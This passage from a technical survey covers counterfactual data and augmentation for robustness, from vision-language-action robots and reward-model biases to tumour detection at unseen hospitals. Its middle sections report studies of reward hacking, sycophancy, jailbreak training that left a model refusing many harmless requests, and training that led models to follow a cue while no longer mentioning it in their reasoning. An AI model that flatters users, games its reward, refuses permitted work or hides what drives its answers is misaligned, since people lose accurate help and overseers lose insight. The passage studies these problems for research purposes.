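Accuracy on both shifted test sets rose for every network, but only CLIP gained more than four points. For CLIP, the researchers trained only the final classifier and left the pretrained features unchanged. Those features may already have suited drawings, which are common in web-scale pretraining data. The edits may therefore have helped the classifier use features that ordinary training had neglected.

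Most of CLIP's gain on ImageNet-R came from the way the method fills the regions. Choosing regions by the search described above, without the mixed filling, raised accuracy from 31.6% to 34.8%. Adding the mixed filling raised it to 49.7%. Three simpler ways of choosing regions each raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, so adding altered copies is not enough. Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with adding the same number of ordinary photographs, or with filling randomly chosen regions in the same way. The second comparison would show whether the search improves accuracy enough to justify its share of the 54% increase in training time.

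Label-flipping edits can teach a model to notice small differences between an image and its caption. In *CF-VLM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to change one attribute or action in a picture, such as the colour of an apple or whether a player hits the ball. The original caption no longer fits the edited picture, so they trained the model to give the mismatched pair a lower similarity score than the original pair. They also used pairs in which both picture and caption had changed.

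On ARO, a benchmark about attributes and relations, CLIP scored 71.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 89.4% when edited samples were added to the training data. The score of Qwen-VL, a larger model, rose from 86.8% to 93.2%. Adding one edited sample for every original doubled the training data, so the comparison did not control for dataset size. ARO also tests differences much like those in the edits, and Joshi and He's results show that gains on the kinds of edit used in training may not carry over to other kinds.

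### Robots that follow the scene

A robot can also learn to ignore its instructions if the scene alone reveals the task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers often record demonstrations of only a few tasks in each scene, so the model can learn to perform the usual task whenever it sees that scene.

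The researchers first removed the instructions from tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated scenes they had used to evaluate the models. They then gave new instructions that the robot could carry out in the same scenes, such as picking up an object that had previously been in the background. The table shows success rates.

| Model | Trained task, with instruction | Trained task, no instruction | New instruction, performs the new task | New instruction, performs the trained task |
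|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The near-perfect scores in the first column are therefore weak evidence that these models follow instructions. Some of the failures on the new tasks could be due to a lack of skill, since these tasks may be harder, but the models often performed the old task instead. In one group of scenes, removing the object used in the old task raised average success on the new instructions from 20% to 40%.

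Fang and colleagues reduced the problem without any new demonstrations. At each step, they compute one action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one from the image alone, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and exaggerate the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Suppose −1 means moving towards the old object and +1 towards the new one. If the image alone gives −1 and adding the instruction changes it only to −0.2, then $\omega=2$ gives an action of 0.6, and the robot moves towards the new object. When a separately trained image-only model supplied $a_{\text{uncond}}$, this method raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%, so exaggerating the difference helps little when the instruction has almost no effect.

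The counterpart of a label-flipping edit would be a demonstration of a different task in the same scene, with a matching instruction. Fang and colleagues did not train on such demonstrations, but the LIBERO-Goal part of LIBERO provides indirect evidence that they could help. Its scene stays the same, and only the instruction determines the task. All three models succeeded at least 95% of the time with the instruction and at most 10.2% of the time without it, so they learned to use the instruction when the training scene did not reveal the task. A direct test would compare adding demonstrations of new tasks in the other scenes with adding the same number of demonstrations of the old tasks.

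## Counterfactual pairs for reward models and language models

A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same question, and gives every answer a score. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. If $r(q,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to question $q$, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$ is

$$P(a_1\succ a_2\mid q)=\sigma\big(r(q,a_1)-r(q,a_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

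Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

### What people's choices leave open

Suppose that in every recorded pair, the preferred answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other. A reward model will score the preferred answer two points higher if it gives two points per unit of accuracy, two points per unit of length, or one point per unit of each. These three scoring rules fit the choices equally well, but a language model trained on the second would learn to write long answers.

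In real data the link is weaker, but reward models can exaggerate it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then edited answers to change one such feature at a time. Across five features, the correlation between the feature and preference averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

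A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs does not show how easily a language model can exploit it. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematical problems with several reward models, including InfoRM and a standard one. InfoRM picked the better solution in 66.1% of in-distribution pairs, close to the standard model's 67.9%. Yet training with InfoRM lowered the language model's accuracy from 66.9% to 48.0%, while training with the standard model raised it to 67.8%. InfoRM's scores had drifted far from the accuracy of the answers.

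### Naming the biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five features they considered undesirable: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took training pairs in which neither answer showed it and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They then trained the reward model to score the preferred answer above the rewritten one.

For example, someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The preferred answer is "ten minutes" and the rejected one is "three minutes". The rewrite, which becomes the new rejected answer, might be "What a thoughtful question! Three minutes is perfect."

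The researchers fine-tuned four reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. They then tested the models on 100 new pairs per feature that differed mainly in that feature, and three people judged each pair. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges on 39.4% of pairs before fine-tuning and 32.5% after. The skew gap, the difference between how often the models and the judges picked the biased answer, fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

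| Feature | Change in how often the model picks the biased answer | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 points | −3.4 points (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. For lists, the original reward models already picked the structured answer about as often as people did, so penalizing lists moved them away from human judgement. The original models also picked flattering answers less often than people did. For flattery, agreement with people may be the wrong target, since a developer might not want a reward model to pick flattering answers as often as people do.

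The design of the pairs contributes to this overcorrection. In every new pair, the answer with the feature is ranked lower, even if the feature should make no difference. The rewritten answer was also worse before the rewrite, so a reward model can rank the pair correctly without learning anything about flattery. Labeling an answer and a flattering copy of it as a tie would isolate the feature better.

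Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. The share of long answers picked fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9% on average.

All these tests used the same biases as training, and the same language model wrote both sets of rewrites with the same kind of instructions. The results show that the training carries over to new questions, but they give little evidence about whether it would carry over to a sixth bias that nobody had identified. Earlier work on text classifiers showed that training on narrow edits can make a model worse at handling the kinds of changes those edits leave out.

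### Changing the qualities that matter

Crome, a Google DeepMind method described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), does not require a list of biases. It asks a language model which qualities should decide the comparison, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The language model then upgrades or degrades an answer on one of these qualities to make a pair. A third kind of pair consists of two existing answers placed under an unrelated question and labeled a tie. The table gives an invented example of each kind.

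| Kind of pair | Question | First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade in accuracy | How do I get a firm egg yolk? | Boil the egg for ten minutes. | Boil the egg for three minutes. | First is better |
| Degradation in explanation | How do I get a firm egg yolk? | Boil the egg for ten minutes, because heat takes time to reach the yolk. | Boil the egg for ten minutes. | First is better |
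| Tie | Which river flows through Paris? | Boil the egg for ten minutes, because heat takes time to reach the yolk. | Boil the egg for ten minutes. | Tie |

The first two kinds use the ordinary preference loss. For a tie with a score difference of $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal.

The ties matter because an edit often changes more than one thing. In the second row, removing the explanation also makes the answer shorter. Suppose a reward model gives $a$ points for the explanation and $b$ points for the extra length. The first answer then scores $a+b$ higher, so $a=b=1$ and $a=2$, $b=0$ both give a loss of 0.13. For the question about Paris, the explanation adds nothing useful, so the scores differ only by $b$. The tie loss is 0.81 for $b=1$ and 0.69 for $b=0$, so training now favours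 the reward model that gives no points for length, even though nobody specified length as something to ignore.

A large network could satisfy every tie of this kind and still favour long answers in normal use, by rewarding length only when an answer addresses the question.

Srivastava and colleagues kept only the generated pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or unsure. They compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. These are the RewardBench accuracies of reward models that compare two answers directly, with Gemma-2-9B as the base model and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor.

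| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Crome's average score was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's in all six comparisons, which covered three base models and two kinds of reward model. Crome did better on safety and reasoning in all six, but worse on difficult chat in three.

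reWordBench tests for spurious features, which RewardBench does not target. It changes RewardBench's material in 23 ways that preserve its meaning, including paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant code. Crome was the most accurate on 21 of them, although it had trained on none. Here the test biases did differ from any the developers had named in training.

Much of the lead over RRM, however, comes from Crome being a better reward model in general. Accuracy fell by 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench for Crome and by 21.5% for RRM. Similarly, a second version of Crome, with the weaker Gemma-3-27B as the editor, led RRM by nearly as much on RewardBench (2.6 points) as on reWordBench (3.2 points). The added robustness is clearer in the comparison with the ordinary reward model, which this version led by 4.5 points on RewardBench and 7.9 on reWordBench.

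In further experiments, every version with ties did better than upgrades and degradations alone. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best result came from ties in which the editor rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content but keeps the rejected answer's style. Both answers then address the question, so a reward model cannot learn to score them equally by ignoring length only in irrelevant answers, which may explain the better result. But the tie label is wrong whenever the rewrite fails to match the content.

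Srivastava and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of several answers, and used GPT-4 to judge the picks. Crome's pick won 28.0% of comparisons and RRM's won 14.1% when there were 4 answers to choose from. With 32 answers, Crome's won 45.5% and RRM's won 22.0%. Crome won about twice as often in both cases, so the larger margin with 32 answers reflects fewer ties rather than a growing advantage under stronger selection. The judge may be biased, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models acting as judges picked flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked them about half the time.

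### Separating features inside the reward model

CausalRM, a method from Yang and colleagues that uses no edited answers, splits the network's internal description of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from the first part only. An extra predictor is trained to predict people's choices from the second part, while the network is trained to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original description. The first part should then hold what people care about, and the second part the rest.

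This procedure gives the network no information about which features are irrelevant. A spurious feature that predicts people's choices is useful in the first part, and training removes it from the second. CausalRM also limits how much information the first part can hold. This limit may reduce reliance on weak shortcuts, but it cannot distinguish a spurious feature from a real one that predicts equally well.

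The method nevertheless did well in a test with a flattering prefix, "Sure, here is the response:". In training, the researchers added it to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If they did so independently, the answer with the prefix was the preferred one in 94% of the pairs where only one answer had it. In the test, they added the prefix to 30% of both kinds, so it no longer predicted which answer was preferred. The table gives accuracy on dialogue data and, in brackets, the change from a model trained and tested without the prefix.

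| Reward model | In-distribution data | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% (−11.4 points) | 53.9% (−5.8) |
| InfoRM | 66.8% (−4.0) | 57.3% (−2.5) |
| CausalRM | 70.6% (−1.7) | 61.2% (−1.1) |

InfoRM limits the information in its description without splitting it, and it avoided most of the loss, so the limit may matter more than the split. The prefix was the same in training and testing and only its link to the label changed, so the experiment tested what happens when a known shortcut stops working.

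In the length test, CausalRM's average reward barely changed between groups of shorter and longer mathematical solutions, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other reward models gave higher rewards to shorter ones. This test is less informative because the groups contained different solutions, and longer ones may belong to harder problems. Comparing short and long versions of the same solution would show whether length itself affects the reward.

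Without any injected prefix, CausalRM beat the standard reward model by 2.6 points on unseen datasets in both mathematics and dialogue. It also led on in-distribution data, by 2.2 points in mathematics and 1.7 in dialogue, so only a small part of the gain is specific to new data.

### Teaching a language model to ignore a cue

Developers can also train the language model itself on counterfactual pairs. A common target is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Consistency training teaches a model to answer alike with and without an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard version in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*:

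1. Ask the model a question without the cue and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is B".
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the question with the cue.

This is a label-preserving edit in which the model's own response serves as the label, so nobody needs to know the correct answer.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on only one kind of cue, suggested answers, worded in many ways, and tested it on new questions with nine kinds of cue. For most cues, the table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer because of the cue. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the answers, it shows how often the model changed its answer. They trained the control model on its own responses to ordinary questions.

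| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Black square that marked correct answers in the examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Misleading outcome of a bet | 34% | 33% | 25% |
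| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the two answers | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the average effect of the other cues fell by 37%. The control accounts for about a third of that 37% reduction. When training used a single wording of the suggestion, the average effect of the other cues fell by only 20%, another sign that varied edits help. Answers always appear in some order, so no version of a question lacks that cue, and consistency training cannot target it in this form. When the researchers paraphrased whole questions, the trained model was no more consistent than the control.

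Newer models show smaller but still useful gains against sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared this method with one that matches the model's internal activations, rather than its responses, on the two prompts. The table shows how often the models avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, with accuracy on the unchanged questions in brackets.

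| Model | Before | Matching responses | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 79.5% (82.3%) | 80.1% (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 89.2% (89.1%) | 86.7% (87.8%) |

The test questions came from different datasets but again used a suggested answer as the cue, so these figures do not measure transfer to other cues. The source of the training responses also mattered. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old responses from GPT-3.5, its accuracy on unchanged questions fell to 66.4%.

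They also applied the method to jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's refusal. The test mixed jailbreaks seen in training with new ones. For Gemini, matching responses lowered the jailbreak success rate on one set from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also made the model too cautious. On a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

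### When the response without the cue is wrong

Consistency training teaches a model to behave with the cue as it does without it, whether that behavior is good or bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first fine-tuned models to be sycophantic and then applied the same two methods. Sycophancy rose by 10.0 points on average when they matched responses and by 18.8 points when they matched activations. The results of matching responses varied a lot, with sycophancy falling in 35% of runs, while matching activations gave more consistent results.

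The two studies' findings are compatible because Irpan and colleagues started with models whose responses to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic, whereas Africa and Mani's models often showed the unwanted behaviour even on clean prompts. In a wider comparison of consistency methods on Llama models, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions but hardly changed in versions already trained to follow instructions. Developers should therefore check the clean responses before using them as targets. Irpan and colleagues did this for jailbreaks, keeping only requests that the model refused when asked directly.

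### Following a cue without mentioning it

Responses written without the cue never mention it, so training on them can teach a model to leave the cue out of its written reasoning while still following it, which makes the behaviour harder to detect. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B on one cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on that cue and five others.

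Their alternative rewards only the final choice. Let $p$ be the share of sampled answers that follow the cue, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share that give the same answer without it, and $T$ equal to 1 if a particular answer follows the cue and 0 otherwise. The reward for that answer is

$$-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p).$$

With $p=40\%$ and $p_{\text{ref}}=5\%$, an answer that follows the cue gets −0.21 and any other answer gets +0.14. When the two shares are equal, the reward is zero. Whether the reasoning mentions the cue does not directly affect the reward.

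Both methods made both models follow the trained cue less often, and standard consistency training had the larger effect. On the five other cues, the two methods helped Llama about equally, but GPT-OSS improved on average only with rate matching. Standard training made GPT-OSS much more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had inserted as its own earlier reply. This was the only test cue with more than one turn of conversation.

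Standard training also made both models mention the cue less often when adding it had changed their answer. Rate matching largely avoided this, except on GPT-OSS's trained cue. Rate matching needed 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for standard training, but it sampled 128 answers to each version of every question, or 16,384 in total.

Some of these switches happened by chance, because the test questions were hard (the models answered at most a quarter correctly) and the researchers sampled only one answer per prompt. The cue did not cause these switches, so an accurate explanation would not mention it. As a method reduces the cues' influence, chance switches make up a larger share of the remaining switches, so a model could mention cues less often without hiding anything. Chance switches cannot fully explain the drop in mentions, however, because the two methods reduced Llama's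 switches on the untrained cues equally, but only standard training made it mention those cues less.

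## One problem compared across methods: tumour detection at an unseen hospital

Researchers have used all three kinds of added knowledge to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. A developer starts with labelled microscope images from a few hospitals and needs a detector that works at another hospital, which has supplied no labels. The usual benchmark is Camelyon17-WILDS, the version of the Camelyon17 slides in the *WILDS* collection.

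### The data and the available knowledge

The benchmark contains 455,954 patches of 96 by 96 pixels, cut from 50 slides. A patch counts as tumour if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain tumour tissue. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives the exact split.

| Part | Hospitals | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same three | 33,560 |
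| OOD validation | A fourth | 34,904 |
| Test | A fifth | 85,054 |

Before scanning a slide, technicians colour the tissue with two dyes, hematoxylin for the cell nuclei and eosin for the rest. The resulting colours differ between hospitals, and earlier research cited in *WILDS* suggests that this is the main way their slides differ. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), the scanners also differ, with three of the five hospitals sharing one type and the other two each using another. All five hospitals are Dutch, as *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) notes, so a hospital in another country could differ more from the training hospitals than the test hospital does.

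Half of the patches at each hospital show tumour, so recognising the hospital does not help a model guess the label, although it helped the pneumonia classifier. But Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, found that tumour and normal patches in the training hospitals differ in average colour. A model can partly separate them with a colour threshold, but that threshold may be wrong for a laboratory that stains its slides darker.

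Developers know three useful things about this task. Tissue has no upright direction, so turning a patch does not change the diagnosis. The data record which hospital each patch came from. A slightly darker or lighter stain also does not change the diagnosis.

### Ordinary training

In *WILDS*, ERM was 93.2% accurate on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital, where guessing would give 50%. A single model trained for *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* scored 96.6% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two new hospitals.

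ID accuracy is almost useless for choosing a model here. Among the networks that *Accuracy on the Line* compared, those with 95% ID accuracy had accuracies from about 50% to 95% at the test hospital. This variation remained after averaging over ten training runs for each type of model, so the random seed alone does not explain it. *WILDS* therefore uses the fourth hospital to choose models.

Each hospital also contributed only about ten slides, so the 85,054 test patches are far from independent, and a small difference in accuracy may come from one or two slides. Training with more seeds does not reduce this uncertainty.

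### What rotation and hospital labels add

Rotation equivariance helped only a little. ConvNeXt-C4, the equivariant network that Hölzl and colleagues trained on a similar set of tissue patches, beat the ordinary ConvNeXt by 2.25 points on Camelyon17. A small gain makes sense because patches have no preferred orientation at any hospital. Equivariance reduces the number of patches a network needs, but doesn't correct for differences in staining between hospitals.

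With hospital labels, developers can use objectives that compare environments. The table shows accuracy at the test hospital, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets. *WILDS* used 10 seeds per method. Gao and colleagues used 20 and reported standard errors, which are converted here to standard deviations.

| Objective | *WILDS* | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3% (6.4) | 65.2% (11.6) |
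| CORAL | 59.5% (7.7) | 62.3% (13.4) |
| IRM | 64.2% (8.1) | 62.4% (13.9) |
| GroupDRO | 68.4% (7.3) | – |

None of these objectives beat ERM in either study. CORAL was 10.8 points worse than ERM in *WILDS*, more than three times the standard error of the difference. In the later study it was 2.9 points worse, less than one standard error, so the evidence that CORAL does harm is weak. A developer who trained each method once could easily get any ranking.

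Three training hospitals give these methods little to compare. Under the linear condition Rosenfeld and colleagues derived, three environments can rule out at most two unstable features, and staining and scanning probably affect more than two.

### Changing the stain

Gao and colleagues used the third piece of knowledge directly, by training on patches with randomly altered stain. This is a label-preserving edit that a short program can make. The method, stain colour jitter, comes from earlier work on tissue images. It relies on the fact that the negative logarithm of a pixel's brightness is roughly proportional to the amount of dye. A fixed matrix $M$ describes how each dye absorbs red, green and blue light, so the program can convert a pixel $x$ into dye amounts $S$, change them and convert them back:

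$$S=-\log(x+\epsilon)\,M^{-1},\qquad x'=\exp\big[-(\alpha S+\beta)M\big]-\epsilon .$$

The factor $\alpha$ is a random number close to 1, $\beta$ is a random number close to 0, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. At the strongest setting the researchers considered, $\alpha$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1.

Suppose there is only one dye, $\alpha=1.1$ and $\beta=0$. A pixel that let through 50% of the light now lets through 47%, one that let through 10% now lets through 8%, and clear glass stays clear. The nuclei keep their shapes and positions, so the patch keeps its label.

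The researchers trained DenseNet-121, an image classifier, from scratch with several kinds of augmentation. The learning rate was the same throughout, and each method had the same number of tuning runs. The brackets contain standard errors over 20 seeds.

| Augmentation | Held-out patches from the training hospitals | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% (2.0) | 65.2% (2.6) |
| CutMix, pastes part of one patch into another | 84.7% (2.6) | 60.9% (2.2) |
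| MixUp, blends two patches | 86.9% (2.2) | 69.4% (2.1) |
| LISA, mixes patches of the same class across hospitals | 91.0% (1.6) | 73.6% (1.4) |
| RandAugment, random standard image changes | 94.9% (1.0) | 75.3% (1.7) |
| Stain colour jitter | 96.7% (0.1) | 90.5% (0.9) |

Stain jitter was 15.2 points better than the best alternative and 25.3 points better than no augmentation. It also lowered the standard deviation across seeds from about 12 points to 4. RandAugment's standard set includes colour and contrast changes, which may explain part of its gain.

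### Why the choice of augmentation matters

Gao and colleagues explain these differences by dividing input features into four kinds, based on whether they differ between domains and whether they help predict the label in new domains.

| Differs between domains | Helps in new domains | Example in tissue | Example in wildlife photographs | Augmentation that changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Signs of tumour common to all hospitals | The animal | None of the three |
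| No | No | Orientation of the patch | Direction the animal faces | Generic |
| Yes | Yes | Cell features related to cancer stage | Habitat | Domain-invariant |
| Yes | No | Stain colour | The exact trees in view | Domain-invariant and targeted |

Generic augmentation, such as flipping, leaves the spurious features in place. Domain-invariant augmentation randomizes everything that differs between domains, including useful features such as the way a tumour's appearance varies with cancer stage. Most patients at two of the training hospitals have an earlier stage of cancer, but nearly half of those at the third have a later one. Targeted augmentation randomizes only the spurious features.

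The researchers analyse the three kinds of augmentation in a linear model. The average of each domain-dependent feature, such as stain darkness, varies across domains with variance $\tau^2$, and individual examples vary around their domain's average with variance $\sigma^2$. The label depends on the domain's averages for the useful features, with weights $\beta_{\text{robust}}$, and on features that do not differ between domains. The spurious features do not affect the label.

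A model can still learn to use features such as stain darkness because the training data come from only a few hospitals. Suppose that, of three hospitals, the one with the most advanced cancers also has the darkest stain. A model can then use darkness to infer the stage. More patches from the same hospitals would not correct this, because they would show the same link between stain and stage.

Let $D$ be the number of training domains, $p$ the number of domain-dependent features, and $\gamma^2=\tau^2/\sigma^2$. Define

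$$C=\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\,\|\beta_{\text{robust}}\|^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

This is the extra error a model makes, compared with the best possible model, by ignoring every domain-dependent feature. With unlimited examples from each domain, the expected extra error in new domains is as follows.

| Augmentation | Expected extra error |
|---|---|
| None or generic, if $D<p$ | At least $C(1-D/p)$ |
| Domain-invariant | Exactly $C$, for any $D$ |
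| Targeted, if $D$ is large enough | At most of the order $C\,(\log D)/D$ |

For example, with 5 useful and 500 spurious features, $\gamma^2=10$ and 200 training domains, the extra error is at least $0.60\,C$ without augmentation, exactly $C$ with domain-invariant augmentation, and at most about $0.06\,C$ with targeted augmentation. Targeted augmentation does better because the model only has to learn the weights of 5 domain-dependent features instead of 505.

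However, the theorem does not cover Camelyon17, which has only three training domains. Its condition on $D$ requires at least 29, even if there is only one useful domain-dependent feature. The shortcut also has a different source. In the linear model, a spurious feature carries no information about the label within a single domain. In Camelyon17, every hospital has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so colour can predict the label only if the two classes differ in colour within hospitals. The theory is a good guide to what an augmentation should preserve, but the 15-point gain does not follow from it.

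### Wildlife cameras and birdsong

Two other datasets provide a more direct test, because the researchers tried versions of the augmentation that preserve the useful domain-dependent features and versions that don't. The first dataset consists of photographs from fixed wildlife cameras, with 243 cameras in the training set. Both versions cut out the animal and paste it onto a photograph with no animal in it. The targeted version only uses empty photographs from cameras that have recorded the same species, which roughly preserves the habitat. The other version uses empty photographs from any camera.

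The second dataset contains five-second recordings of birds from nine training microphones and three test microphones. The program pastes a bird call onto another recording, either from the same region or from anywhere. The network receives each recording as a spectrogram, a picture of the sound, and the program varies the spectrogram's colours to imitate different microphone settings.

The table gives macro F1, a score that combines missed and false detections and gives each class equal weight.

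| Training | Wildlife, known cameras | Wildlife, new cameras | Birds, known microphones | Birds, new microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5% | 30.2% | 70.0% | 27.8% |
| Best generic augmentation | 48.9% | 33.3% | 71.2% | 31.8% |
| Pasting onto any background | 47.1% | 34.7% | 76.0% | 33.7% |
| Pasting onto a matching background | 50.2% | 36.5% | 75.6% | 37.8% |

Matching backgrounds added 1.8 points for the wildlife photographs and 4.1 for the bird recordings, which supports the advice to preserve useful features. On known microphones, the bird models did about equally well with and without matching, so an in-distribution test would not have shown the difference. Pasting animals only onto backgrounds from the same country gave 36.7%, nearly the same as matching by species, so habitat is a plausible explanation for the gain.

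The results fit the theorem on domain-invariant augmentation less well. In the theorem, randomizing all domain-dependent features gives a higher error than the lower bound for no augmentation, but here pasting onto any background gave well over half of the total improvement in both datasets. The reason may be the amount of data. In the researchers' simulations, models trained on 100,000 examples followed the theory. With 5,000 examples, generic augmentation also reduced the error, and domain-invariant augmentation beat no augmentation when there were few domains. With limited data, a model is more likely to memorize individual examples, and almost any augmentation makes that harder. Real datasets seem to have this problem as well as the domain shift that the theorem addresses.

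For Camelyon17, Gao and colleagues did not test a version that also disturbs the features related to cancer stage. The evidence that these features matter comes from differences between patients, not from an experiment on tissue.

### Pretrained networks and recent results

Pretraining has since reduced the need for stain jitter. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model, it reached 96.0% at the test hospital without stain jitter and 97.1% with it. The gain from jitter fell from 25.3 points to 1.1, though it still removed more than a quarter of the remaining errors.

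Newer work often starts from networks pretrained on tissue images. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (Zheng, Chan and colleagues, November 2026) compares three classifiers on the features of Phikon, a network pretrained on about 40 million such images. Two are Gaussian processes, which predict from a patch's similarity to training patches, and the third is a small neural network. One Gaussian process averages the predictions of 1,000 sampled classifiers that fit the training data, and the other uses a faster approximation. The researchers kept Phikon unchanged and also trained two image networks from scratch.

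AUROC in the table is the probability that a random tumour patch gets a higher score than a random normal patch.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Tumour patches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon, sampled Gaussian process | 0.992 | 97.3% | 3.1% |
| Phikon, approximate Gaussian process | 0.994 | 84.8% | 30.4% |
| Phikon, small neural network | 0.956 | 81.1% | 37.7% |
| U-Net from scratch | 0.893 | 81.7% | 21.7% |
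| Vision transformer from scratch | 0.651 | 54.8% | 79.8% |

The small neural network on Phikon's features did no better than U-Net, so a pretrained network alone does not ensure good accuracy at a new hospital. The approximate Gaussian process ranks patches as well as the sampled one but is 12.5 points less accurate. Half of the patches show tumour, and it misses 30.4% of those. These misses account for its entire 15.2% error, so it almost never labels a tumour-free patch as tumour. At the new hospital, its scores for tumour patches are too low for the usual 50% threshold.

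Lowering the threshold would probably recover most of the lost accuracy. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.994 would allow about 96% accuracy. Zheng and colleagues attribute the better probabilities to sampling, but acknowledge that the two Gaussian processes also differ in other ways. Each neural network was trained only once.

The choice of pretrained network also matters. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of eight networks, using one Camelyon17 hospital at a time and testing on each of the others. Mean AUROC over the 20 pairs of hospitals ranged from 0.885 for CLIP to 0.996 for Virchow2, which was pretrained on tissue images. Pretraining on tissue probably included slides stained at many laboratories, so it may have covered the test hospital's colours even though the classifier was trained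 without that hospital's slides.

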